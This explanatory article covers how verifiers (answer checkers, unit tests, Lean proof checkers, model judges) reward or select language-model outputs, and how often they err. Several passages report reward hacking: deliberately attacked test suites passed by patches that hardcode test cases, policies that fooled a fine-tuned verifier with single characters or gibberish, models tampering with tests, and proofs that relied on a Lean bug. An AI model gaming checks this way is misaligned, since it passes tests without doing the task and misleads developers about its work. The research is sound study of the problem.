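# Verifiers in language-model training and inference: how their reliability shapes outcomes

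## What a verifier does in training and at answer time

A verifier is a program or model that accepts, rejects or scores the output of a language model. Some verifiers are a few lines of code that compare two numbers, and others are large language models acting as graders. During training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the training procedure changes the model so that outputs of the rewarded kind become more likely. At answer time, developers use the verdict to choose one of several candidate answers or to guide an answer in progress, without changing the model. In practice, verifiers make mistakes, and the same mistake can have different consequences in training and at answer time.

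### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a text, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". To write text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the next token. Because each draw involves chance, the same question can yield a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

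The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over whole outputs. A policy may answer a given problem correctly one time in four. A verifier is useful because it can identify the correct answers, with varying reliability.

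### One problem, two uses

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem like this one. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

Suppose a developer trains a model on this problem. The training loop, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Rate or Fate?*, samples several outputs, scores them, compares the scores and updates the weights. The model writes a group of solutions, say 16, the number per question that DeepSeek-AI (2025) used for *DeepSeek-R1*. Perhaps four of them end in 6, and the other twelve end in something else, such as 3, the result of counting one dozen to a batch. A short program extracts the final number from each solution, compares it with the answer key, and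 gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25, so the four matching solutions score above average and the other twelve score below it. The update then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the four and less likely to write solutions like the twelve. An output's reward relative to its group is its *advantage*, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, computes it in roughly this way. If all 16 solutions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

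The changes that a verifier's verdicts cause during training remain in the model's weights even if the developer later discards the verifier. These changes also affect the model's answers to other questions, because the same weights produce all of its answers.

Suppose a user asks about Beth's cookies after training, when the weights no longer change. The system that Cobbe and colleagues built drew 100 solutions to each problem, ranked them by a verifier's estimate of the probability that each was correct, and returned the top one. A policy that reaches 6 on a quarter of its attempts will almost certainly reach it many times in 100, and a good verifier will rank one of those solutions first. Selecting that solution does not change the policy, so each attempt is no more likely to reach 6 when the next user asks the same question.

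In training, the developer chose the problem and has its answer, but a user's question usually comes without one. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes verification at answer time as scoring or selecting outputs without access to the true labels. The verifier has to use other evidence, for example by running a program, checking a proof or assessing the reasoning in the text.

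In *inference-time control*, the second use of a verifier, the verdicts decide which output the system returns or how generation continues while the model answers, and the weights stay fixed. (*Inference* means running a model after training.) *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes accepting or rejecting each candidate on its own, which allows a system to keep drawing until one passes, from comparing candidates and returning the best. A verifier can also score unfinished solutions, so that the system extends the promising ones and drops the rest. In *Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (2026), the evaluating model is prompted only to judge whether an output is unreliable or unacceptable, and is told not to supply a corrected answer. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time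 Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) applies inference-time control to robots. A verifier scores candidate movements, and the robot carries out the best one. The policy does not change, so any gain comes from the extra computation alone.

Developers combine the two uses when they collect the outputs a verifier accepted and train a model on them. Stroebl and colleagues point out that datasets for reasoning models are often built this way. The verifier's verdicts then indirectly change the weights, and the model is trained to imitate any wrong outputs the verifier accepted.

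### Three families of verifier

Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by what they compare an output with.

- *Answer checkers* extract the final answer, put it into a standard form and test whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. A good one recognises that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number.
- *Execution-based checkers* run the output. They run a program against unit tests, which feed it chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, or they pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean.
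- *Model-based verifiers* are language models that judge the output, either because a prompt instructs them to or because a developer trained them for the purpose. A *process reward model* belongs here: it scores the individual steps of a solution.

A single project may need all three. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used string matching and a mathematical equivalence checker for some datasets, test cases for Python problems, and a small language model as judge for trivia, science and medicine. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replied "YES" or "NO". The same kinds of verifier supplied the training rewards and measured the results. This is convenient, but an error common to both stages can look like progress. The study therefore used two more judges, from other model families, to re-mark part of the output. Stroebl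 and colleagues, working on code, found faults in accepted programs that they would have missed if they had used the same tests to select the programs and to grade them.

### How verifiers entered training

Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, used their verifier only at answer time. They released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems that includes the cookie problem. One model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, the researchers labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict the label. Ranking solutions with the verifier improved results about as much as making the generating model 30 times larger.

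The use of verifiers in training got its name three years later. Developers were already using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model trained to predict people's preferences. In *Tülu 3*, an openly published recipe for refining language models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced that reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. They called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. They acknowledged that earlier work had trained models this way on mathematics alone.

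RLVR spread after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. For its first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct final answers, programs that passed their test cases, and output that followed a set format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen *reward hacking* with them, in which a policy earns the measured reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models.

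### Why checking can be easier than solving

All of this requires a verifier for problems that the model does not yet solve reliably. It is often possible to build one, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. A sudoku, Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, takes a long time to fill in and moments to check, because the solver has to search through many candidates and the checker looks at only one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a verifier can also generate solutions by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the gap between solving and checking lies in the computation that the search takes. Whether an algorithm can avoid that search in general is the P versus NP question, which remains open. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that some constraints on text are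 quick to check even though generating text that satisfies them is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. In the cookie problem, too, a checker has to repeat most of the arithmetic unless it has the reference answer, which makes the check trivial. Somebody has worked out that answer in advance, and the verifier can reuse it for every solution the model writes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a reference helps a model-based verifier. On competition mathematics, one large model's agreement with the true verdicts rose from 0.72 to 0.98, on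 a scale where 1 is perfect, once it could see the reference answer. They also describe a task where comparing an answer with a reference is harder than checking it directly. If the task asks for any network that contains a loop, looking for the loop is easy, but deciding whether the network matches a reference network is hard.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models check solutions better than they produce them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Their judgments matched those of human annotators on a consistently larger share of steps than the models had got right. A verifier that approved every step would only have matched the annotators on the correct steps, so the models showed some discernment, although a tendency to reject steps would also have scored well on solutions full of errors. *The Future of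 Facts* (2026) found that models checked factual knowledge better than they generated it only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. It also cites work on other tasks in which models generated better than they verified.

### What a verifier checks and what its designer wants

If one of the 16 solutions to the cookie problem reads "4 + 2 = 6, so each person gets 6," the answer checker finds the 6 and gives the full reward. That verdict is right if the developer wanted only a correct final number, but wrong if the developer wanted a model that reasons soundly. Cobbe and colleagues noticed the same thing in the labels for their trained verifier, where some solutions reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

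Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward that the designer intends from the reward that the verifier emits, which is the one that training uses. The two differ in every family of verifiers. Unit tests check a program on a finite list of inputs, but the designer wants it to work on every possible input. A judge's "YES" means only that a text looked correct to another model. Even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes its formal statement, and a person or a program may have translated the original problem into the wrong statement. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as *oracle verifiers*, meaning verifiers that never accept a wrong output. That is accurate as long as the formal statement is itself the goal. An oracle in the stricter sense, one that never errs in either direction about what its designer wants, is often only an ideal.

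### Error rates and precision

Once the designer has defined what counts as correct, a verifier can err in two ways. It can accept a wrong output (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, so the *false-negative rate* is 1 minus TPR.

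When a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 checks 1,000 answers, the outcome depends heavily on how many of them are correct.

| | 20% of answers correct | 2% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |
| TPR minus FPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |

*Precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, falls from 69% on the easier problems to 16% on the harder ones, even though the verifier has not changed. The harder set has more wrong answers, and the verifier accepts 98 of the 980 wrong answers and 18 of the 20 correct ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR divided by FPR, which is nine here, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49.

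The last row of the table is *Youden's J*, TPR minus FPR, which Rad and colleagues trace to a 1950 paper by Youden. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, so its verdict gives no information about correctness. Below 0, it accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones. In training, if the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct answer in the example receives 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.10, and J is the difference. For a user who receives an accepted answer, precision is more useful than J because it is the probability that the answer is correct.

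The example holds TPR and FPR constant while the problems get harder, but Gupta and Joshi report that real verifiers' error rates change with the difficulty of the problem and with the policy that generates the answers. A rate measured on one set of outputs therefore may not hold for another.

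## Answer checkers, unit tests and proof checkers, and their errors

Answer checkers, unit tests and proof checkers apply fixed rules, and most of their errors come from outputs that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Answer checkers tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Test suites tend to accept programs with faults that no test covers. When a proof checker is used, the error is usually in the statement to be proved rather than in the proof. Published error rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals: all correct answers, all rejected answers, all the tasks in a benchmark, or only the tasks that models find hardest.

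### How an answer checker compares two answers

Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 1/2 and a model's solution ends in 0.5. Before comparing the two, the checker has to find the answer in the solution. Developers often ask the model to box its answer with a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the checker looks for that command. If the model omits the box, such a checker finds no answer and marks the solution wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

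The checker then normalises both answers, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs and replacing different commands for a fraction with a single one. Whether it accepts the answer can then depend on how it compares the two. A string comparison rejects 0.5 as a match for 1/2 because the characters differ. A numeric comparison converts both answers to decimals and accepts them if they differ by less than some tolerance. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program such as SymPy to test whether two expressions are equal, so it can also match x(x + 1) with x² + x. The numeric and symbolic methods work only if the software can parse both answers, and a parser for ordinary arithmetic may fail on a fraction in LaTeX.

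It is not always clear whether the checker should accept 0.5, because whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question and the scoring criterion (*AutoVerifier*, 2026). If the problem asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 0.5 is arguably wrong. Some benchmarks avoid this difficulty by restricting the answers, which narrows the range of problems they can include. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, whose designers chose problems with answers that are numbers or objects SymPy can represent.

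### How often answer checkers reject equivalent answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four answer checkers without using model outputs. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote each one in ways that preserve its mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rewrite that a checker rejected was therefore a false negative, so nobody had to judge individual cases.

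| Checker | Rewrites tested | Accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 28,570 | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and SymPy comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it could not parse (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify library, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
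| Math-Verify library, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Both Math-Verify settings accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, although they belong to the same library. The string normaliser rejected conversions between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, in 25.4% of 1,725 trials, and the plain-expression setting rejected them in 19.1%.

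The ranking of the four checkers needs some care because Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it is claimed to handle, so the number of rewrites differs. The string normaliser rejected every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2, but these rejections did not count against it. The rewrites also do not occur in these proportions in real models' outputs, so the percentages show how much the choice of checker can matter but do not estimate the false-negative rate in training.

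The same audit found that the cascade accepts some wrong answers because it allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000. For a reference answer of 10,000, this tolerance equals 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when the reference was smaller. The false-positive rate over all 1,287 off-by-one trials was 16.0%, which does not show this threshold.

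### Correct answers among the rejections

The largest audit of real outputs is in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A model with 7 billion weights wrote four solutions to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in reinforcement learning, rejected 226,000 solutions that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models then re-examined these, and the researchers counted a solution as correct only if both models classified it as correct. By this measure, 87,000 of the rejected solutions (38.5%) were correct.

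The 38.5% figure is a share of the solutions that Prime Verifier rejected. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote four solutions to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total, so the 87,000 wrongful rejections are less than 9% of its responses. The figure is also not a false-negative rate, which would be the share of all correct solutions that Prime Verifier rejected. It shows that a rejection from this checker was weak evidence of a wrong answer.

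The labels seem sound, since Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the solutions by hand and disagreed with one label. However, they checked only solutions that both models had approved, so there may be more correct solutions than the labels show. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. More than half of the rejections were wrong for problems from one collection of Chinese school mathematics.

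Other studies also found that rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which these checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics and accepted between 86% and 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers are more often phrases, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In a separate study of 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives.

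### Wrong reference answers

A checker can compare two answers correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. If the answer key for the cookie problem listed 3 instead of 6, every correct solution would fail, and every solution that counted one dozen per batch would pass. This error produces both false negatives and false positives, and a better comparison method would not prevent them.

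Faulty references are not rare. Gupta and Joshi cite figures showing that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, have wrong reference solutions. About 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. In a sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors. In another study they describe, 16.4% of the model answers collected as wrong were in fact correct, because either the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

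### What a test suite leaves unchecked

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the only unit test uses the list 1, 2, 3. A function that returns the last element would pass. A system that samples new programs until one passes would return that function to the user, and training would reward it.

Researchers can estimate how often incorrect programs pass by adding tests and counting the programs that no longer pass. Gupta and Joshi report that extending HumanEval to 80 times as many tests lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each problem. They also report that the original tests for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, accepted 15.30% of the programs that an extended suite rejected.

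The second figure is not an exact false-positive rate, because the extended suite also makes errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on the original MBPP tests and recorded every program that earned a reward but failed the extended suite. In one model family, an examination of all these programs found that only about half were wrong. The rest had failed the extended suite for other reasons. A longer test suite is a better reference than a short one, but it can also reject programs that do what the task requires.

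### Tests for changes to real software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes larger tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a problem that users reported and developers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. Hidden tests from the original fix check that the problem is gone, and other tests check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from 1,699 that were each reviewed by three experts. Many training environments for programming models have the same design, so faults in these tests matter for training too.

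In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for false positives by attacking the tests. Rajan gave a language model the report, the tests that the fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the correct patch, and asked it to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct one on 6 to 12 further inputs, and counted the passing patch as wrong if the results differed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests accepted a wrong patch in 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). With the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One patch produced the right settings only for the file names that appeared in the test.

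Gupta and Joshi give a rate of 28.5%, from an earlier version of the study. Rajan has since found that for three of the 14 tasks counted then, the only patches that passed were copies of the correct fix. The new rates may still include acceptable patches that merely differ from the official fix. They fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if one counts only differences on inputs that the report itself describes. The attacker also saw an excerpt from the correct patch, which a model in training would not have. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. The 49 tasks come from only two of the 12 projects.

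An attack on a test suite shows which wrong outputs the suite would accept, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary outputs exploit the gap. To measure that, Rajan examined patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train a programming model. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from it on an input that the report described. A language model reviewed these 169 cases and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong. Reviews by two models gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of the cases. In two other training sets, the corresponding rates were 5.4% and 2.3%. All of these rates are shares of accepted patches, so they are comparable with precision but not with the false-positive rate.

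### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests written by people can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, each reviewed by at least six software engineers. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these descriptions covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.

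The 138 tasks are the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so they are not a random sample. If 59.4% of them are faulty, that is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, plus any faulty tasks among the 362 that nobody audited. The sample also favours tests that reject correct patches, which make a task look hard, over tests that accept wrong patches, which make it look easy. The audit is therefore compatible with Rajan's results, and the same benchmark can have many errors of both kinds.

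OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of those as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's published estimate is about 30%. Tests that checked too little were the main problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents, and 9.4% according to the engineers.

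OpenAI attributes the tests' strictness to the fact that developers wrote them to confirm one particular change to their own project and had no reason to allow for other ways of making it. In HumanEval, each task specifies the function's name and what it should return, so a test can hardly depend on anything else. Human-written tests are most likely to accept incorrect code when they check small, self-contained functions.

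Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, published a revision the same year (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Its 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that automated audits had flagged. They repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or its environment | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
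| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | The task becomes too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But in 223 of them, the only specific change was to files used for grading, often to stop the software from running thousands of irrelevant tests and exhausting its memory or time. Such a fault can make a correct patch fail on some runs and pass on others, so the total does not mean that two thirds of the tasks were broken.

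The revision dealt mainly with false negatives. When a task's tests checked too little, the engineers usually discarded the task instead of writing new tests, and they could discard only the tasks whose weakness somebody had noticed. When Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, 23 still accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted only of a table with the 16 queries used in the tests. Stronger models can also tamper with the tests themselves. Dan and colleagues try to prevent this by grading each patch in a fresh copy of the software.

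### Tests written by language models

Writing more tests by hand is expensive, and developers increasingly use language models to do it. The results so far suggest that the generated tests can replace one kind of error with another, rejecting correct patches instead of accepting wrong ones. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would block the wrong patches found in the first attack, and then ran the new tests on the correct patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it, so a training run that used these tests unchanged would have penalized the correct fix. In the cases that Rajan examined, the causes were simple mistakes, such as importing a module from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of what the documentation says.

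The sample is small, with only 11 tasks, and the tests come from one model that is no longer among the strongest. Rajan also cites SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of model-written test suites, in which only 9.21% both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. Developers who have a known correct solution can catch the worst tests by running each test on it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who wrote it, not on its family.

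### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, given the axioms. But the kernel has no access to the original problem, so it cannot detect a bad translation into Lean.

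Small differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics make such translations error-prone. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. The natural numbers include 0, so a theorem meant for positive integers may also cover 0, which its author never considered. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a problem about the smallest period N of a repeating pattern. The translation assumed that no number below N is a period, but under the formal definition 0 always is one. No N could satisfy the assumption, and any conclusion follows from an assumption that cannot hold. A model could therefore write a valid proof in a few lines without solving the actual problem.

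Other errors make the statement false. One problem concerns the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and defines u as y − 2x. The Lean version let u be any integer, so the claimed formula fails for almost every u and no proof can exist. The source of the problem had also swapped two variables in the formula, so even a faithful translation would have been false.

In training, every attempt at a false statement gets a reward of 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. When a statement's assumptions contradict each other, the model gets a reward for finding the contradiction.

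Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five benchmarks for such faults with programs that look for risky patterns, such as division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. They obtained 4,833 findings across 13 published versions with 10,318 problems. These figures don't give an error rate, because many versions contain the same problems, one problem can produce several findings, and a risky pattern may be harmless. The software proved that something was wrong in 398 findings. Of these, 208 came from ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, most of them because files declared axioms that a proof could simply cite. The search also misses translations that are well formed but express a different problem. To find those, the researchers relied on human judgement and on language models, which raised many false alarms.

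In two smaller tests, correcting faulty statements changed models' scores. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had proven faults. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In ProofNet, where some translations had been weaker than the original problems, corrections lowered success rates. Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them can partly cancel in an average, so a plausible overall score does not show that the individual statements are sound.

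Errors in the software around the kernel are another risk. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command that searches for a proof could report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. The Lean developers have since fixed it.

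Translation causes more of the errors when a verifier has to translate every answer automatically. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns a model's answer into a formal statement and accepts the answer if it can prove the statement in Lean. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong despite the formal check.

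## Language models as verifiers, and their errors

Rule-based checks work when there is a definite answer to compare with or a program to run. Medical advice and financial memos usually have neither, so developers have a language model judge them. A language model can also recognise a correct answer written in a form that no programmer foresaw.

Language models, however, often have a higher false-positive rate than rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that in the study of 500 MATH problems where a rule-based checker had no false positives, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Its Youden's J was therefore about 0.50, against 0.90 for the rules. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones in another study they cite.

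### How developers build model-based verifiers

A *discriminative verifier* typically reads a problem and a proposed solution and returns a single score. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) built one from a language model with 1.5 billion weights by replacing its last layer, which computes next-token probabilities, with a small network that outputs one number. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from ten models and labelled them with the rule-based checker Math-Verify. Training increases σ(*a* − *b*) for every pair of a correct solution with score *a* and a wrong one with score *b*. The logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The scores rank solutions but are not probabilities of correctness, so a developer who wants a verdict has to choose a cut-off. Math-Verify's errors also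 enter the labels, so if it rejects a correct solution because of a stray full stop, the verifier learns to give such solutions low scores.

A *generative verifier* writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict such as "Correct". Any capable language model can do this when prompted, without labels, and developers can improve it with training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label answers by comparing them with references. They then had a small model write eight assessments of each answer and trained it on those whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. Writing out reasoning takes a lot of computation. Montgomery and colleagues calculate that checking 32 solutions to a competition problem took their discriminative verifier 2% of the computation used to write the solutions, and took Heimdall, a generative verifier, more than 150%.

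A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution after reading the problem and all the steps so far. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers combine the step scores in different ways. Skywork's model estimates at each step the probability that the solution will succeed, and the last estimate serves as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's model looks for the first error, and the lowest step score serves as the solution's score. In the cookie problem, a step that takes two dozen to be 12 should therefore give the whole solution a low score under Qwen's method, even if the later steps are sound. The training labels can come from people who mark individual steps, as in PRM800K. Developers can also estimate a step's chance of success by having a model finish the solution many times from that point and counting the correct endings.

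A *rubric judge* reads a question, a response and a list of criteria, and decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward combines these decisions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares the criteria to unit tests because each one checks a single property of the output. The judge is often a prompted general-purpose model, so it needs no training labels of its own, but someone has to write the criteria.

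All four kinds can work on tasks without a reference answer because their standard of correctness comes from labels on other problems, the model's own knowledge, or the rubric. Other model-based verifiers receive a reference answer.

### Rules against models: a comparison

Huang and colleagues studied verifiers that see the reference answer, first on fixed answers and then in training. They collected two answers to each of 4,000 problems, 1,000 from each of four mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels, a fifth of them on general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

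Three rule-based checkers had the near-perfect precision already described when they graded answers from a strong reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, ranged from 78% to 95% depending on the checker and the dataset. Recall was lower for strong models than for weak ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only strong models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. A better policy can therefore go unrewarded for a larger share of its correct answers.

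The researchers then gave the answers that the HuggingFace checker (Math-Verify) had rejected to model-based verifiers. A small general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, found an average of 49% of the correct answers among them, with an average precision of 68%. After the fine-tuning described above, these averages rose to 62% and 73%. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, because only the fine-tuned version also saw the original question. On DeepScaleR, the dataset used for the main training runs, however, precision was 70% before fine-tuning and 69% after.

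Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which started with an average score of 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. They checked each answer with the rules first, then used the verifier model only on those that the rules rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Precision on fixed answers | Recall on fixed answers | Best average score after training | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | No |
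| Rules, then the general-purpose 1.5B model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the same model after fine-tuning | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | Yes |
| Rules, then general-verifier, another fine-tuned model | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | No |

The precision and recall columns are for DeepScaleR, and the third verifier is within half a percentage point of the second on both measures. Yet after about 450 training iterations, the third verifier's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores on a sample of answers from every checkpoint showed no such increase. Towards the end of the run, GPT-4o's scores fell steeply and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the fine-tuned verifier accepted both. The score of 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the collapse.

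The result held on other data. On a second mathematics dataset, the policy scored 55.5 when trained with the exploited verifier, 58.7 with rules alone, and 60.6 with general-verifier. On general science, training with the exploited verifier lowered the policy's score from 36.4 to 35.9, while training with general-verifier raised it to 45.0.

Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, since general-verifier was also fine-tuned and generative, and no policy exploited it in these runs. The general-purpose model was vulnerable too. When Huang and colleagues tried such tricks on it directly, it accepted an empty symbol as an answer in 23.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find this vulnerability.

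One recommendation is to use discriminative verifiers, which return a verdict without writing any reasoning first. One such verifier, xVerify-3B, almost never accepted answers designed to trick it, and in a training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Because it writes no reasoning, a misleading answer has no intermediate text to influence. But xVerify-3B is also twice as large as the exploited verifier and had different training data, so the run does not isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

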